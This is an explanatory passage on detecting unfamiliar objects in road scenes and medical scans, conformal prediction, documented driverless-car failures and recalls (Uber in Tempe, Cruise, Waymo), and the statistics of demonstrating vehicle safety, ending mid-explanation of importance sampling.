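Researchers usually test detectors for road scenes pixel by pixel, so a detector has to locate the strange object as well as notice it. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) is one of the main benchmarks. Its anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, showing 26 kinds of object outside the 19 standard Cityscapes classes, such as animals and unknown vehicles. Its obstacle track has 327 images with 31 kinds of obstacle on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The organisers keep the answers private and score submissions on their own server.

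*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists recent results. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the pixels a detector scores as most unusual are anomalous. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous ones. Papers in this field also call this rate FPR95, although it is the reverse of the measure used above.

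| Detector | Anomaly track: precision | Anomaly track: false alarms | Obstacle track: precision | Obstacle track: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 | 40.8% | 5.0 | 12.7% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 1.98% | 93.2 | 0.20% |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9 | 4.90% | 95.3 | 0.07% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 | 54.3% | 88.9 | 0.30% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.51% | 90.6 | 0.07% |

Detectors have improved rapidly since 2022, but none is best on every benchmark. PixOOD does badly on the anomaly track, yet it scored 93.6 for precision on a version of Lost and Found, where LARAD scored 77.8. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

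LARAD uses layout because many earlier detectors had learned to look for unusual textures. A traffic cone looks familiar and is harmless beside the road, but it is dangerous in the middle of a lane. Mu and colleagues therefore made more than 6,000 training images by cutting ordinary background objects out of Cityscapes images and pasting them onto the road, so that only the objects' positions were wrong.

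Whether a false-alarm rate of 0.07% is low enough depends on the same base rates as before. In the obstacle track, obstacles cover about 0.12% of the image area and ordinary road about 39%, so at that false-alarm rate roughly four in five flagged pixels would belong to real obstacles. If only one image in 10,000 contained an obstacle and empty roads produced false alarms at the same rate, fewer than one flagged pixel in 2,000 would belong to a real obstacle. Software can reduce false alarms by discarding isolated pixels, but it may also discard small obstacles.

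Detectors score lower on whole objects than on pixels, because object-level scoring gives large and small objects equal weight. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that its own detector scored 48.7 out of 100 at the object level on the anomaly track and 70.1 on the obstacle track.

The test images also show easier conditions than many real roads. Chan and colleagues collected 85 more images at night and in extreme weather, such as snowstorms, but left them out of their numerical experiments because they differed so much from the training data. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) found that models with good benchmark scores often did worse in low light and dense fog. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that another test set, Fishyscapes Static, uses pasted objects much like those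 in outlier exposure, so a detector may learn only to spot pasting.

Pretraining also makes high scores harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply when a model's pretraining data included the supposedly unfamiliar images. LARAD starts from DINOv2, and the anomaly track's photographs came from the web, so its pretraining data may have included similar things. That would help on the road but make the benchmark a weaker test of how LARAD handles something truly new. *DriveOSS* reported in October 2026 that unseen objects were still a major challenge for 3D perception in its 52 real driving scenes, which include rain, snow and darkness.

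### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

False alarms are less of a problem in hospitals than in cars, because a radiologist can review a doubtful scan later the same day. The model handles the cases it is most confident about and refers the rest to the radiologist.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans, gets 100 wrong, and refers the 200 with the lowest confidence to doctors. If 80 of its mistakes are among those 200, only 20 of the remaining 800 answers are wrong, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%. If confidence has nothing to do with accuracy, the referred scans contain only about 20 mistakes. The other 800 answers still have an error rate of about 10%, and the doctors have gained little from reading 200 extra scans.

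When Byun and colleagues tested medical vision-language models on fixed-choice questions, the stated confidence of one model, InternVL3-8B, barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Referring the least confident fifth of its answers for review would therefore catch only slightly more than a fifth of its mistakes.

Referral also fails when a model is confidently wrong about the patients who most need a doctor. A model that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them may classify an untreated patient as healthy with high confidence. A feature-based detector might not flag that scan either, since an X-ray without a drain is ordinary.

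Results on medical images don't show that any one detector is best. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, one comparison found that no method beat maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure, while feature-based scores led on OpenMIBOOD, another medical benchmark. A hospital would need to test a referral rule on its own patients and separately check how many dangerous cases the rule fails to refer.

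### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The method works with any classifier, even one whose confidence isn't calibrated.

Suppose engineers want the set to contain the right label 90% of the time. They run the classifier on 999 labelled images kept out of training and give each a score of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigned to the right label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th, $q$, as the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every label $k$ that satisfies

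$$1-p_k(x)\le q.$$

If $q$ is 0.8, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. A figure scored as 55% adult, 40% child and 5% barrier produces the set {adult, child}, so a cautious planner would leave room for a child.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new image comes from the same mix as the 999, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set includes the right label. This requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the images carries no information.

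Distribution shift breaks this condition. In fog, the classifier may give the right labels much lower probabilities than before, pushing well over 10% of the new scores above $q$. The sets will then miss the right label more often than the guarantee allows, and engineers can't detect this from the procedure until somebody labels the foggy images. If they know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can correct the threshold by reweighting the old images, but only for conditions that those images include.

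Like the expected calibration error, the guarantee is an average over all cases and can hide rare failures. The sets could miss every child in an unusual setting and still be right 90% of the time overall. They will always miss a new kind of object, because its label isn't on the classifier's list. If such objects appear in one frame in 10,000, they lower the overall rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone who monitors only that rate to notice.

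## How unfamiliar situations led to accidents, recalls and bans

A driverless car records what its sensors detected, how its software labelled each object and what path it planned, so investigators can often work out which stage failed. In several of the best-documented cases, the car detected the hazard in time but then wrongly predicted what the hazard would do or chose the wrong response.

Most of the American evidence comes through two federal agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but can't order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes recall filings. Companies write these filings, so the stated cause is the company's explanation, not an independent finding. A recall doesn't necessarily take a driverless car off the road. Waymo owns all its cars and can apply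 a remedy as a software update, sometimes before it files the recall.

### Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her, but never identified her as a pedestrian.

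| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
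| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history (its earlier positions). The label supplied a likely goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

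Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. It then had only one position for the woman, which wasn't enough to show that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software treated her as travelling along the lane like a vehicle or bicycle.

Keeping the old positions could have made a large difference. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second covers about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was still about 50 metres away at the end of that interval. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, so it could still have stopped in time.

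Even the right label might not have been enough. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict their crossing only from their observed movement, and only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than Uber's limits allowed, and in such cases Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second. Uber was worried about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator until that second ended. The software then planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard when that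 would only make a crash less severe. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her. Full braking from 1.2 seconds, under the less restrictive limits Uber adopted later, would have cut the impact speed to very roughly 25 miles an hour.

Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's maker, had installed. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands from the two systems.

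The operator had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Investigators established that the label kept changing and that the software discarded the history each time. The label may have been unstable because the training data contained too few people pushing bicycles across a road at night, but this is an inference. Discarding the history was an ordinary software design decision, and it made any unstable label dangerous.

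After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history and removed the one-second delay. When Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from Tempe, the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Uber ran the test itself, the new version included other changes, and the company's engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

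Uber's earlier record gave little warning. Since September 2016, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in two cases, and in one of these it was a bent bicycle-lane post that was partly blocking the car's way.

### Cruise: the wrong response to a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car, so it didn't account for someone possibly being underneath.

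Pulling over is a safety manoeuvre that makes sense after most minor collisions because it clears the road, but here it added to the woman's injuries. A human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have known they had hit a person and kept the car still.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason the state gave was that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

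### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars had been stopping for school buses, or starting to stop, and then setting off again too early. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release from August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and set the car moving again.

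If this explanation is right, the failure was in prediction and planning, and Waymo introduced it with an update. It would be an edge case under Koopman's definition, but recording more school buses wouldn't obviously fix software that prioritizes keeping out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. Education Week (2026) reported that violations in Austin continued. The published counts differ because they cover different places and periods. Briefly's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop* quotes a WIRED article of 29 March 2026, and The Autopian, a car website, gives a later figure.

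| Place | Count | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities | 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | NHTSA |
| Austin | At least 19, according to the school district | Apparently up to about the December recall | Briefly |
| Austin | 24 recorded by bus cameras | Before a further case in January 2026 | The Autopian |
| Atlanta | 9, according to the school district | May 2025 to January 2026 | Education Week |

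The August release probably wasn't the only cause, because it can't explain a violation in Atlanta in May. The Austin count is probably fairly complete, since the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News (2026). Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that the same thing was happening unnoticed in districts without cameras.

None of these counts is a rate. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, it's hard to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who also pass stopped buses illegally.

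Waymo also worked with the Austin district to collect recordings of its buses, but according to the headline of the WIRED article, this didn't work. Koopman cites the case as an example of how retraining may not fix a problem. Some later violations may instead have had a cause that retraining the car couldn't address.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, four of them before the agent replied.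 No crash occurred, and NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Floodwater that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, then slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might do the same on other fast roads.

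Slowing down is often the right response to standing water, but a human driver would probably stop if the depth was unclear and other cars were turning round. The filing shows that the system detected the hazard and responded inadequately, but not whether the software underestimated the depth, which would be a perception error, or had learned too little about what to do in a flood. Better detection of water would help little if the planner still only slowed the car in a flood.

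### Closed lanes and police instructions

Waymo's problems with freeway construction were more persistent. The dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and two accounts of the November filings, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
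|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | The same thing happens five more times in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
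| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter closed lanes marked with cones |
| 11 November | California's freeway ban takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars |

The recall documents give 9 November as the date of the incident with three cars, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, when the cars wouldn't yet have had the new software. The 9 November date is more likely to be right, and it fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), which reported on 17 November that the incident had happened the previous week. If so, the update didn't prevent another failure three days later.

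Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. More examples of cones may help a system recognise a line of them as a closure, but a system that recognises the closure and enters it anyway to avoid merging traffic needs different priorities. The filing joins the two causes with "and/or", so some cars may have had both problems.

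One passenger's account slightly favours the second explanation, though a passenger can't tell what the software has recognised. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, who said that his car began behaving erratically as it approached a merge.

Around 10 November, a Waymo car met a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a rolling roadblock, or traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. Hogan found his first one confusing, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because the officer clearly didn't want anyone to pass. The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

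This seems to be a failure to understand context. The car could have correctly detected the police car, its lights and every lane marking, and still missed that the weaving meant "stay behind me". This resembles the stop-sign problem described earlier, except that the clue here is a movement that lasts several seconds. Without the car's records, though, we can't be certain that its perception worked.

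Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported the two November recalls, one for closed lanes and the other for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. At these intersections, Waymo's cars could fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. A car must recognise a raised hand and also tell whether it belongs to an officer, whose instruction can override a green light, or to an ordinary pedestrian, whose wave can't. Hogan points out other difficulties, such as what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the officer directs it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. According to Rivers, Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal problem when it filed the recall, but was still working on closed lanes.

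California's Department of Motor Vehicles based its ban on the repeated entries into construction zones, where people were working close to traffic. The roadblock incident also contributed. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the November filing, but the ban was reasonable, in part because workers in a closed lane don't expect cars to drive through it at speed.

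### When a car asks for help

A driverless car that can't resolve a situation can contact a remote assistant, a person at a distance who gives it information or advice. Koopman argues that robotaxis can't yet operate safely in general use without such people. He sets out four conditions for the arrangement to work:

1. The car knows when to ask.
2. The assistant understands the scene.
3. The assistant has enough time and control to resolve the problem.
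4. The assistant's answer is right.

It is difficult to determine when a car should request advice because models are often overconfident about unfamiliar things. The school-bus recall shows that a car may also fail to request advice when it has recognised everything correctly, if its software calculates that moving off is the helpful thing to do. The car in the flood had more reason to request advice, since it had detected water that might be impassable, but the recall filing does not mention a request.

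On 12 January, the Waymo car in Austin met the first condition by stopping and asking a sensible question, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. It's unclear whether the assistant also misunderstood the scene. The video may have been poor, or other cars driving past may have made it seem that the bus was about to leave. Koopman says an assistant may need to review the moments before a request, because a live view can miss something important.

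Even rare mistakes add up across a large fleet. If assistants received five requests for help per car per day and answered one in 1,000 wrongly (both rates are invented), a fleet of 4,488 cars would get about 22 wrong answers a day. Most would probably cause only a delay or a wrong turn. For the few questions where a mistake could kill someone, a company could require two assistants to agree before the car moves. The added safety would justify waiting another minute behind a school bus.

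Koopman also recommends training, qualification and monitoring for assistants, because the car often can't correct their mistakes. If a car requests the colour of a traffic light and the assistant gives the wrong one, for instance, the car can't be expected to work out the right one. NHTSA had already asked about such decisions before the January incident, in a letter of 3 December requesting the criteria that the software or a remote assistant used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped bus.

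Delays in remote assistance are a particular problem on freeways. An assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, and a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 290 metres every ten seconds. It could be deep inside a construction zone before the assistant understands what is happening. Slade said that nobody was picking up while his car was in a closed lane at 70 miles an hour. He may have been calling passenger support instead of the people who assist the software, but he still couldn't get help when he needed it. Waymo's June remedy included letting remote assistants do more after a car enters a freeway construction zone, which suggests that they had previously been able to do too little.

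The car in Tempe had a human fallback inside it, which failed for a similar reason. The alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive person to respond. In the Cruise crash, a remote assistant would have needed to find out whether someone was under the car before it pulled over. Koopman gives almost the same example of information that a remote view may not include.

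The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 caused a different problem, because many cars needed help at once. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

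Suppose a city has 800 self-driving cars and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car normally asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute and there is little delay. But suppose that during a power cut each car can drive for only five minutes between requests. The assistants can still answer only 40 a minute, so each car gets help about once every 20 minutes. It spends about five of those minutes driving, half a minute being helped and 14.5 minutes waiting. At any moment, about 580 cars are stopped in the road, waiting for help.

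Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, since most would have little to do the rest of the time. Waymo said it would instead give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but it leaves more decisions to the software in conditions it rarely encounters. Koopman recommends that companies also plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before one affects a large fleet.

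### Withdrawing from difficult conditions

A company can also quickly stop its cars from driving where they have trouble by narrowing the operational design domain. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving on roads at risk of flooding the same day its car entered the water, without first having to find the cause or retrain anything.

Uber scaled back much further after Tempe. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its cars drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 miles an hour. The lower speed reduces the danger from whatever the model fails to recognise, including things nobody has thought of.

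Narrower restrictions work only if engineers can describe the dangerous conditions in advance. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map. Flooded roads are harder to exclude, since a burst pipe can cause a flood on a dry day. An officer may start directing traffic at almost any intersection, so no restriction on roads or weather would reliably keep cars from encountering hand signals.

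Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the morning and afternoon hours when children were using school buses. The January violation happened at about 7:55 on a Monday morning, so this restriction would have prevented it. It would also have taken the cars off the road when many people wanted to travel, and it wouldn't have covered buses running at other times.

Waymo paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Some trips become much slower on local roads, and some passengers will drive themselves or take a taxi instead. This could offset part of the safety benefit, because local roads have more pedestrians and junctions, and human drivers also crash. But the pause was probably the safer choice while the cars kept entering closed lanes, because construction workers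 are exposed to vehicles moving at freeway speeds.

Withdrawal also reduces the supply of new examples, because a fleet that stays off freeways doesn't record freeway closures. Waymo plans to continue testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). This would let it collect some of the missing examples with a person ready to intervene, though from far fewer cars.

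Waymo has to convince California that its corrections work before it can return to the state's freeways. Paoletto reports that this includes showing that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The state has good reason to ask for more than another software update. Waymo returned to the freeways in June, about five weeks after withdrawing, with software meant to recognise construction zones better, but by the autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again.

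## Testing for events too rare to wait for

California could find out whether Waymo's next fix works by letting the cars back onto the freeways and counting their mistakes. This would take a long time if the mistakes are rare, and could endanger people if they are serious. So engineers also try to make rare events happen sooner on test tracks and in simulation, then calculate how often those events would happen on real roads.

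### What a clean record can show

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at random, at an average rate of $r$ per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-rn}$. If that chance is below 5% for some rate, a clean record would be surprising at that rate, so engineers can rule the rate out with 95% confidence. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

$$e^{-rn}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

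Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to the 2013 American fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its own rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

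The required distance has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the fatality rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives about 272 million miles. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, which raises the distance to about 294 million miles.

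These are best cases because they assume no deaths. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the fleet would need 465 million miles at the 2026 rate. Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is better. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would cover 275 million miles in 16 months but would need 53 years to cover 11 billion.

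Software engineers had reached the same conclusion long before RAND. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock cited neither of two 1993 papers, one of which was Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because such programs often fail on the same inputs, and proving that a particular set doesn't would take just as much testing.

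The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, treated the problem as one of updating beliefs. Suppose that before any driving, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After $n$ miles without a failure, the chance of driving another $m$ without one is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

A fleet with 300 million clean miles therefore has only an even chance of another 300 million.

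Engineers already have some confidence in a driverless car from designing and testing it, and another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argued that road miles should add to that confidence. This can greatly reduce the number of miles needed. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and assume the worst about the other 10%, that the rate is just above the human one. About 81 million miles without a fatality then bring them to 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If they start out only 50% sure, they need about 321 million, which is more than the rule of three requires. The saving therefore comes mostly from the initial 90%, which the engineers have to justify with some other kind of evidence.

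### Old miles and changing cars

The rule of three assumes that the rate stays the same for all $n$ miles. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the experience gathered before it. For example, an update introduced the fault that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses.

If a company whose fleet drives 4 million miles a week updated its software weekly and counted just the miles driven with the current version, it could rule out only fatality rates above 75 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the human rate. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, as researchers usually do for other safety technology, and evaluates each new release separately before it goes on the road. Pooling seems reasonable if updates mostly make small improvements, but it can't reveal a fault in last week's release,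 because last week's miles are such a small part of the total.

The human benchmark changes over time too. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. It also varies with road, weather and driver. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, such as one between low-risk driving and an average that includes high-risk driving.

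Koopman called the RAND study dated because of such problems, while Ladkin replied that nothing about its calculations was dated. These views are compatible. The calculations are correct for a car that never changes, but real cars change, so a company usually needs more evidence than the calculated amount.

### The crash record of driverless fleets

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so researchers can draw usable conclusions from them sooner. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, because other driverless companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

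Waymo (2026) published its latest figures on 24 September, covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. Its crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records in the same areas, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

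*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study of driverless-car crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Companies have to report even trivial scrapes involving driverless cars, so the researchers read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the driverless-car crashes met this standard. The researchers then compared the Waymo crashes in this group with police-reported crashes in the same cities from 2021 to 2024.

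| Comparison | Waymo's miles | Crashes | Expected at human rates | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all reportable crashes | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, non-fatal injury | 50 million | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, any injury | 271 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

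The expected numbers are approximate, and the intervals in the last two rows are calculated from the crash counts as if the human rates were exactly right. They aren't, and they vary a good deal with the choice of benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, partly because they include the whole urban area and don't adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the company's benchmark and about 76% fewer than the independent one.

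About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This probably explains part of the reduction in injuries but not most of it, since Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag opened, and its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. Results for smaller groups of crashes are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, based on only two crashes, and a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists, based on three. In Waymo's larger dataset, the rate of injury crashes with cyclists was 86% below the human rate.

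Overall, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets. Teoh and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to new cities or other companies. They also caution that crashing less often than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### Few crashes but repeated failures

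The same fleet had several recalls while it was building up this record. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported one of them just before the end of the period Waymo's figures cover.

Part of the explanation is that most human crashes are ordinary. At human drivers' crash rates, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. A car that never speeds and has no driver to be drunk or distracted by a phone can avoid many crashes like these, even if its software can't interpret a rolling roadblock.

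Failures in unusual scenes also seldom end in a crash. Suppose a fleet makes one such dangerous mistake every 4 million miles, and one in 100 of these mistakes seriously injures someone (both figures are invented). This would add one serious-injury crash every 400 million miles, raising Waymo's rate from about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. Against a human benchmark of 21, the reduction would fall only from 95% to 94%, even though a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would make such a mistake about once a week.

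The statistics also leave out some of the places where the cars failed. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a meaningful freeway comparison. The incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes could therefore hardly affect the result.

An average can also hide a shift in who bears the risk. Koopman lists "risk transfer" among the things that matter besides the overall rate. A fleet could save many drivers and passengers and have an excellent overall safety record while putting road workers in more danger than before.

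### What the record says about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. A fleet that matched the national death rate for human drivers would have a 6% chance of causing no deaths over 271 million miles, so even zero deaths would narrowly miss the usual 95% confidence standard.

The national rate counts deaths on all roads, while crash studies usually count the vehicles involved in fatal crashes, so it isn't quite the right comparison. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 such vehicles over 222 billion miles of human driving on surface streets in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence because human drivers would have had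 only about one over the same distance.

People have since died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after another car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Crash statistics normally include such cases regardless of fault. With totals this small, one or two of them can change the result, even though they may reveal little about how the software handles rare scenes.

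### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, the usual remedy for rarity, lets engineers avoid most of the waiting.

An engineer can estimate a crash rate by simulating $n$ drives in which random events, such as when another driver brakes and how hard, have the same probabilities as on real roads. If a drive ends in a crash with probability $p$, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Since $np$ is the expected number of crashes, an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If one drive in a million ends in a crash, that means simulating 100 million drives.

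With importance sampling, the engineer draws the drives from a different distribution $Q$, in which crashes are common, and multiplies each result by a weight:

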